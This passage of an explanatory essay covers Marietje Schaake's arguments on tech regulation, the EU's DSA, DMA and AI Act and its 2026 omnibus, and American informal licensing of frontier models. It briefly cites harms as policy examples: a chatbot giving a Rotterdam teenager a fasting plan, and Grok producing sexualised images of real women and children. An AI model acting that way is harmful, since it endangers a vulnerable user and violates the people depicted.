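Excluding executives entirely would also be impractical because they have most of the information. Lawmakers can question them under oath without letting them draft the law, and Schaake's advice is to listen but "never take their words at face value".

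### *The Tech Coup* and national security

Her 2024 book, *The Tech Coup*, extends the argument to companies that most people have never heard of. She told Hendrix that the title refers to a power grab by an ecosystem of large and small firms, including spyware makers and data centre builders, or to "the erosion of power" on the side of democratic governments. These explanations differ, because a coup needs plotters and in many of her examples governments gave the work away. In a passage that Zingales read out, she accuses American presidents of both parties of an "abdication of responsibility", and "abdication" seems more accurate than "coup".

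Schaake's remedies include an expert technology office for every parliament, similar to its legal service. She also wants laws to state broad principles and leave the details to regulators, so that they don't become outdated with each new product. That would help with chatbots that change every month, but it would give even more work to agencies she considers understaffed.

National security is a major subject of the book because companies now run much of the infrastructure it depends on, such as undersea cables and data centres. Schaake writes that when something fails, the companies say security is the government's job. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Bethany McLean, the journalist who hosts Capitalisn't with Zingales, mentioned it as a case where neither companies nor governments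 seemed to be at fault. At Stanford, Schaake was surprised to find people in national security asking whether the state had given too much away, and she thought they might become allies in pushing for regulation.

Security agencies could be awkward allies for anyone who cares about civil rights, because they may want more control over technology companies partly in order to use what the companies know. The Center's takeaways don't cover this conflict, so Schaake's later remarks are the best available guide to her view. She told Hendrix that national security, especially rivalry with China, is one of the few subjects that unite the American parties. Congress can therefore act on it even when it can't agree on data protection or civil liberties.

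Schaake admired President Biden's executive order on commercial spyware, signed in March 2023, and thought it went much further than anything the EU had done. The order limited which spyware federal agencies could use, which gave people some protection from their own government. But Biden justified it partly by the threat to American officials, whose phones spyware had infected. Civil rights benefited because protecting them also served security in this case, which will not always be true.

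Schaake argues that, in general, regulation can restrain governments as well as companies, as data protection law does. European legislators have not always wanted to restrain governments. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence agency can ignore limits on facial recognition that apply to the police.

### Objections from Zingales and McLean

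On Capitalisn't, the hosts asked whether China, which has done more than any other country to regulate the internet, was the model. Schaake rejected the idea. She took from China only the lesson that states remain powerful when they choose to be. Zingales objected that a government that controls technology companies also gains access to their data, and that elected governments abuse power too. Schaake's answer about data protection is good, but it works less well for the inspections she wants, since a regulator investigating the fasting plan would have to read a teenager's private conversations. Inspection powers need their own limits, such as a requirement to get a court's permission.

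Zingales preferred to rely on liability, which lets injured people sue. He cited Fox News, which had agreed to pay the voting-machine company Dominion $787.5 million over false claims about the 2020 election. That was about 5 per cent of its parent company's yearly sales, a larger share than Apple, Meta or Google paid in any of the EU fines above. Lawsuits also make a company more likely to have to pay, at no cost to a regulator. Schaake was willing to include liability, but pointed out that someone still has to write the rules on who is liable.

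McLean asked whether regulation slows innovation. Schaake said it often encourages innovation, and the book gives the car industry as an example. But she also asked, "if innovation suffers but democracy wins, is that so bad?" Zingales replied that democracies make bad choices too, citing American restrictions on stem-cell research. He also blamed Europe's weak record in innovation on its precautionary principle, which favours more research before a product with unknown risks goes on sale.

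Schaake conceded that nobody can guarantee good rules, but said that voters can at least reverse bad ones. Her reply is fair, but it doesn't address how much harm the delay would do. Zingales's explanation of Europe's record is also too simple. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi blamed heavy regulation, but put much of the blame on fragmented markets and a shortage of capital for young companies.

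The hosts' doubt about treating "Big Tech" as one thing matters most in practice. Zingales observed that Pegasus, the best-known phone spyware, is made by a small company and used by governments. Schaake agreed that the dangers differ. Large firms worry her because of the resources they have accumulated, and some small ones because of what they sell. A fine based on turnover makes little sense for these small firms. In 2025 an American judge cut the punitive damages that Pegasus's maker, NSO Group, owed WhatsApp from about $167 million to $4 million, but also banned the company from targeting WhatsApp's users. NSO had warned that such a ban could put it out of business.

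After Schaake left, Zingales complained that she trusted experts and agencies too much. He said companies can capture an agency but would struggle to capture angry parents who see what social media does to their children. McLean thought Schaake had sounded more open to change from below in conversation than in the book. Zingales is right about capture, and Schaake's own column describes how it begins. But parents can act only on what they can see. A family in Rotterdam could take the chatbot away from their daughter, but they couldn't find out how many other children had received the same plan.

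## The European Union's laws and the comparison with the United States

The Center for Humane Technology bases its claim that the EU is ahead of the United States on two laws, the DSA and the DMA. Both had been enacted by November 2022 but had barely begun to apply at the time of the interview, so nobody could have known whether either worked. The Commission named the first 19 platforms and search engines subject to the DSA's strictest duties on 25 April 2023, four days after the episode came out, and gave them until late August to comply. The DMA started to apply in May 2023, and its first six gatekeepers did not have to follow its main rules until March 2024.

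### How the two platform laws work

Under the DSA, every online platform must let people report illegal posts and tell users why it has removed something. The largest platforms must also assess each year how their services might harm elections, public health or children, among other things. They must reduce the risks they find, for example by changing what their algorithms recommend, and pay an independent auditor to check the result.

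The company writes the assessment itself and has little reason to look hard for its own faults. But the duty to write one gives the Commission something definite to enforce. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching videos, without first assessing whether this might be addictive. The Commission opened a case and threatened to suspend the rewards, without having to prove that any child had become addicted. TikTok stopped the rewards within days, and that August it promised to keep them out of the EU permanently.

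The DMA deals with market power. A company normally becomes a gatekeeper if it has either yearly EU sales of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month and 10,000 businesses use each year. Gatekeepers must follow a fixed set of rules. For instance, Apple has to let iPhone owners install apps from other companies' stores, and Google must not rank its own services above those of rivals.

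Antitrust law already forbade some of this, but the Commission first had to define a market, show that a company dominated it and prove abuse. That took almost seven years for Google's shopping results. Under the DMA, the Commission opened a similar case in March 2024 and fined Google in July 2026. That was much faster, but by then chatbots had begun to answer many of the questions people used to type into a search engine.

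### Meta and political advertising

Harris's first example in the interview was that Meta might stop selling political advertising in Europe. Meta was worried about a political advertising regulation separate from these two laws. The Commission had proposed it in 2021, and it took full effect on 10 October 2025. It requires platforms to label political advertisements and disclose who paid for them, how much, and how they were targeted, according to Digital Watch's *Meta to pull all political ads in EU* (2025). The regulation also limits the use of personal data to target them.

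Meta stopped running political ads in the EU on 6 October 2025. In its announcement, *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), the company complained of "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty, and objected particularly to the limits on targeting. Politicians can still post on Facebook and Instagram, but they can't pay to reach more people. Google had announced a similar withdrawal in 2024.

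Harris's example was therefore a good one, but it doesn't simply show that regulation works. The EU wanted voters to see who was paying to influence them, but Meta stopped selling political advertising there altogether. A new party with no followers loses a cheap way to find voters, while an established one keeps its audience. Meta presents the regulation as having removed a product from the market, but the company chose to withdraw rather than sell political advertisements with less targeting.

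The small amount of money involved probably made that choice easier. In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg expected politicians' advertisements to bring in less than half a per cent of the following year's revenue. OpenAI adapted ChatGPT to get back into the Italian market, but a company has much less reason to adapt a product that earns little and causes constant trouble.

### The AI Act and flexible rules

The AI Act sorts most AI by what people use it for. It bans some uses, including manipulating people harmfully or scoring them unfairly in ways that threaten their rights. It allows others, which it calls high-risk, under strict conditions. Euronews (2025) gives examples of software that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications. The makers of such systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight.

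The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 relied on this sorting, which did not suit general-purpose models because a model that can mark an exam, write a poem and recommend a diet has no single use to classify. National governments had noticed the problem before ChatGPT appeared, and they included general-purpose systems in their negotiating position of December 2022. The European Parliament added its own rules for "foundation models" in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding duties that autumn, and the negotiators did not settle the matter until December.

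Developers of general-purpose models must now document their models, share some of that information with companies that build on them, and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. This measure is crude, since a model below the threshold can also be dangerous, but the Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

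The Center's advice that rules be flexible enough to cover new threats looks sensible in light of this history. But the legislators were also lucky that they hadn't finished the law when ChatGPT came out, so they could still add general-purpose models to it. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT two years later, the legislators would have had to reopen an Act they had just adopted.

The EU has since reopened the AI Act with the "digital omnibus" on AI, a package of amendments that took eight months from proposal to publication. One amendment bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. It followed a scandal in early 2026 over Grok, the chatbot on X, which had produced sexualised images of real women and children. This is the kind of correction Schaake had hoped for. But the package also postponed many of the Act's most important rules,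 so lawmakers may be able to weaken the Act as easily as they can extend it.

### The executives' objection

In June 2023 more than 150 executives, including the heads of Renault and Siemens and Meta's chief AI scientist, signed an open letter against Parliament's version of the Act. According to Fortune, they warned of "a critical productivity gap" between Europe and America. They thought innovative companies would leave, and the rules for foundation models would bring disproportionate costs and legal risks regardless of how the models were used.

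Oddly, their alternative resembled Schaake's in that the law would set broad principles and an expert regulator would adapt the details. They also wanted that regulator to stay "in dialogue with the economy". Schaake would presumably object to this, because she distrusts companies' advice on their own rules. People still fight over the content of a flexible law, but much of that fight happens where voters are less likely to notice it.

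Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the ethics of AI, answered that without the Act the burden of compliance would fall on those who develop and deploy AI products, and that this was more likely to stifle innovation. Her argument is strongest for small companies. A Dutch firm that builds a tutoring app on an American model can't inspect the model, so it needs the documentation the Act requires the model's developer to provide.

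Georg Ringe, a law professor at the University of Hamburg, was more worried. Google has "an armada of lawyers", he told Fortune, but a start-up might think twice about launching in Europe. The Act helps start-ups mainly through regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under a regulator's guidance. Governments have until August 2027 to open one in each country, which is late for a company deciding now where to set up. Ringe also saw a possible advantage in regulating first, since many countries had copied the EU's data protection law.

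Nobody can yet say who was right. Europe already trailed America in AI in 2023. The EU's rules for high-risk uses still don't apply, so they can't have caused the gap, though the prospect of them may have discouraged some investment. But Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones in 2024, blaming the DMA. On the other side, Schaake pointed out in *On European digital sovereignty and platform regulation with Marietje Schaake* (2025), a Brookings Institution podcast, that American companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models because they wanted European customers. Most of the leading ones had signed, although Meta refused.

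### What applies in December 2026

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* sets out the calendar as the omnibus has changed it:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The original bans |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties and bans; most transparency rules |
| December 2026 | Bans on sexual deepfakes without consent and child abuse material |
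| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and exams (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The omnibus that postponed the rules on hiring and exams entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they would have applied, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The European Commission had argued that companies could not prepare without technical standards, which the European standards bodies had failed to finish by August 2025. The difficulty is real, because a company told to use good-quality data needs to know what an inspector will accept. But people rejected by software for a job or a loan will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

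Since 2 August, the Commission's AI Office has enforced the duties on general-purpose models. It can inspect models, impose fines and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Responsibility for finished products is divided, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office is responsible for products whose maker also developed the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest platforms, while national authorities supervise most of the rest. The Commission adds that enforcement will depend on member states giving the national authorities adequate resources, a concern about budgets that the Center had raised earlier.

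The EU's laws protect the girl in Rotterdam less than one might expect. The chatbot must now tell her that it is an AI, and her parents can send a complaint to the AI Office. But giving advice about food is not in itself a high-risk use, and the extra duties for advanced models focus on large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including age, might cover a fasting plan that seriously harmed her, depending on how the Office and the courts interpret the ban.

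### Is the United States behind?

US federal law was clearly behind in April 2023. President Biden's executive order that October required developers to report their largest training runs, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. In December 2025 Trump signed another order, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains was intended to pre-empt or penalise "burdensome" state AI laws. Some states had by then moved ahead of Congress. California, home to most of the leading laboratories, had passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Comparing the EU only with the US federal government therefore understates how much America regulates AI.

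In 2026 the federal government began to intervene directly. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which companies would show the government their most powerful models before release. The order explicitly did not require licences. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw the models from all users, including Americans, and restored them on 1 July.

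OpenAI seems to have learned from this. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited about two weeks for what Axios called a green light to release it widely. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, found that officials had also begun deciding which organisations could use new models early. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

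Adam Conner rejects that denial in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The administration finished its framework in August but declined to publish it. In October, Conner noted in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. Both articles are by the same critic of Trump, so they count as one source. But Dean Ball, who used to advise the administration on AI, reached much the same conclusion, describing "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime" in a quote published in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

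The US government can force a company to withdraw a model three days after launch, so it is hardly behind the EU in power. It also moved faster than the EU, whose AI Office still had no power to enforce its rules when Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April 2026. Conner accepts that the action on Mythos may have been justified, and thinks Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict dangerous models.

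The United States is behind in making such decisions through public rules that elected representatives have approved and courts can review. The European Parliament passed the omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (HaystackID, 2026). Anyone can read the result, and companies can challenge the AI Office's fines in court. Congress never voted on the American framework, and the public can't read it.

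Conner's complaint that Trump lacks "explicit statutory authority" needs some qualification, because a 2018 statute does authorize export controls. But Congress passed it to control sensitive exports, and exempted most decisions under it from ordinary judicial review. Conner imagines an administration giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withholding it from the Democrats. There's no evidence that anyone has tried this, but under a secret framework the Democrats might never find out.

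In 2023, Italy's data protection authority also took an AI product, ChatGPT, away from the public with little warning. But it published its order and named the provisions of data protection law that OpenAI appeared to have broken. A government agency can therefore act quickly without acting in secret, even if a security agency would have to withhold more than a privacy regulator does.

### American pressure and European sovereignty

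Europeans lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks because of a decision in Washington that they had no say in. By then Schaake had been warning about this kind of dependence for more than a year. In a 2025 paper for the Dutch Senate, she described Europe's reliance on American technology as almost total and said that companies such as Meta were encouraging a trade war over EU fines.

American pressure on EU law has been fairly open. Ifri (2026), a French institute of international relations, lists entry bans, tariff threats and export controls among Washington's methods. The United States refused entry to five Europeans, including the former commissioner Thierry Breton, over their work on the DSA or research on platforms, according to INACH's *Digital Sovereignty Under Pressure* (2026). In March 2026 the American ambassador to the EU urged it to reopen talks on trade barriers other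 than tariffs. The law firm Steptoe explains that he meant the DSA and DMA.

American officials call the DSA censorship. Schaake replied on the Brookings podcast that it doesn't determine what people may say, and only makes platforms deal with speech that is already illegal and with serious threats to health or democracy. She seems not to notice that including these threats weakens her defense, since disinformation about a vaccine, for example, is often legal, and a platform afraid of a large fine might suppress too much of it. This is a reasonable objection to the DSA, but the American government is poorly placed to make it, because it bars people from the country for helping to enforce a law it dislikes.

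Schaake was more worried that Europe would give way. She told Radsch that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had urged a commissioner not to talk about a competition case against Google. Schaake sees enforcing existing laws as part of sovereignty, and thinks doubt about whether they will be enforced damages their legitimacy. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, made a similar charge in *Von der Leyen's DMA policy jeopardizes Europe's sovereignty*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. The Commission nevertheless fined Google in September 2025 and again in July 2026. It may have delayed or softened some decisions, but it hasn't stopped enforcing its laws.

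In the spring of 2026 Schaake sounded harsher about the European laws, telling Carducci in *From currency to defence, from rights to politics* that EU regulation had generally been too weak and had done too little to create European alternatives. She made an exception for the DSA, especially its transparency rules for algorithms, and saw a real risk that Europe would weaken its digital rules in exchange for lower tariffs. The Center's 2023 summary had instead mainly contrasted a Europe that regulated with an America that had yet to catch up. Schaake had once hoped for American allies in regulating technology, but by late 2025 she thought the United States had stopped taking part.

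Schaake's remedy is to buy and build European technology. On the podcast, she said governments should use their contracts as leverage, because European taxpayers are "feeding the monster that's attacking them". Early in 2026, *Concern about the loss of jurisdiction and agency to US companies* (Schaake, 2026) added that American companies had begun to rebrand themselves as defenders of digital sovereignty. A government that wants independence therefore has to check who controls a service, and which country's courts can demand its data, before trusting such a claim.

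It is unclear how much of its own technology Europe can build. Schaake is encouraged by Ukraine, which became a leading drone maker within a few years because it had to. But Ukraine's cheap drones use many Chinese parts, and training the best AI models costs billions. Europe could more easily replace its office software and some of its cloud services than match the leading American AI labs.

In April 2026 she made the case to Dutch readers in a 144-page pamphlet, *De machtscode* ("the power code"). Its publisher's summary describes a society that gives up more democratic control with each new use of AI in schools, the army and government, and calls for a political response from Europe and the Netherlands. One reader's review lists proposals to test AI before it goes on sale, make enforcement more flexible and build a European set of AI technologies. Another reader wondered why anyone should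 trust Europe more than America or China.

Schaake's best answer to that reader would probably be about jurisdiction. A European company can also hide its records, but if an Amsterdam company had made the chatbot in Rotterdam, a Dutch judge could order it to hand them over, and no foreign government could threaten tariffs to stop the order.
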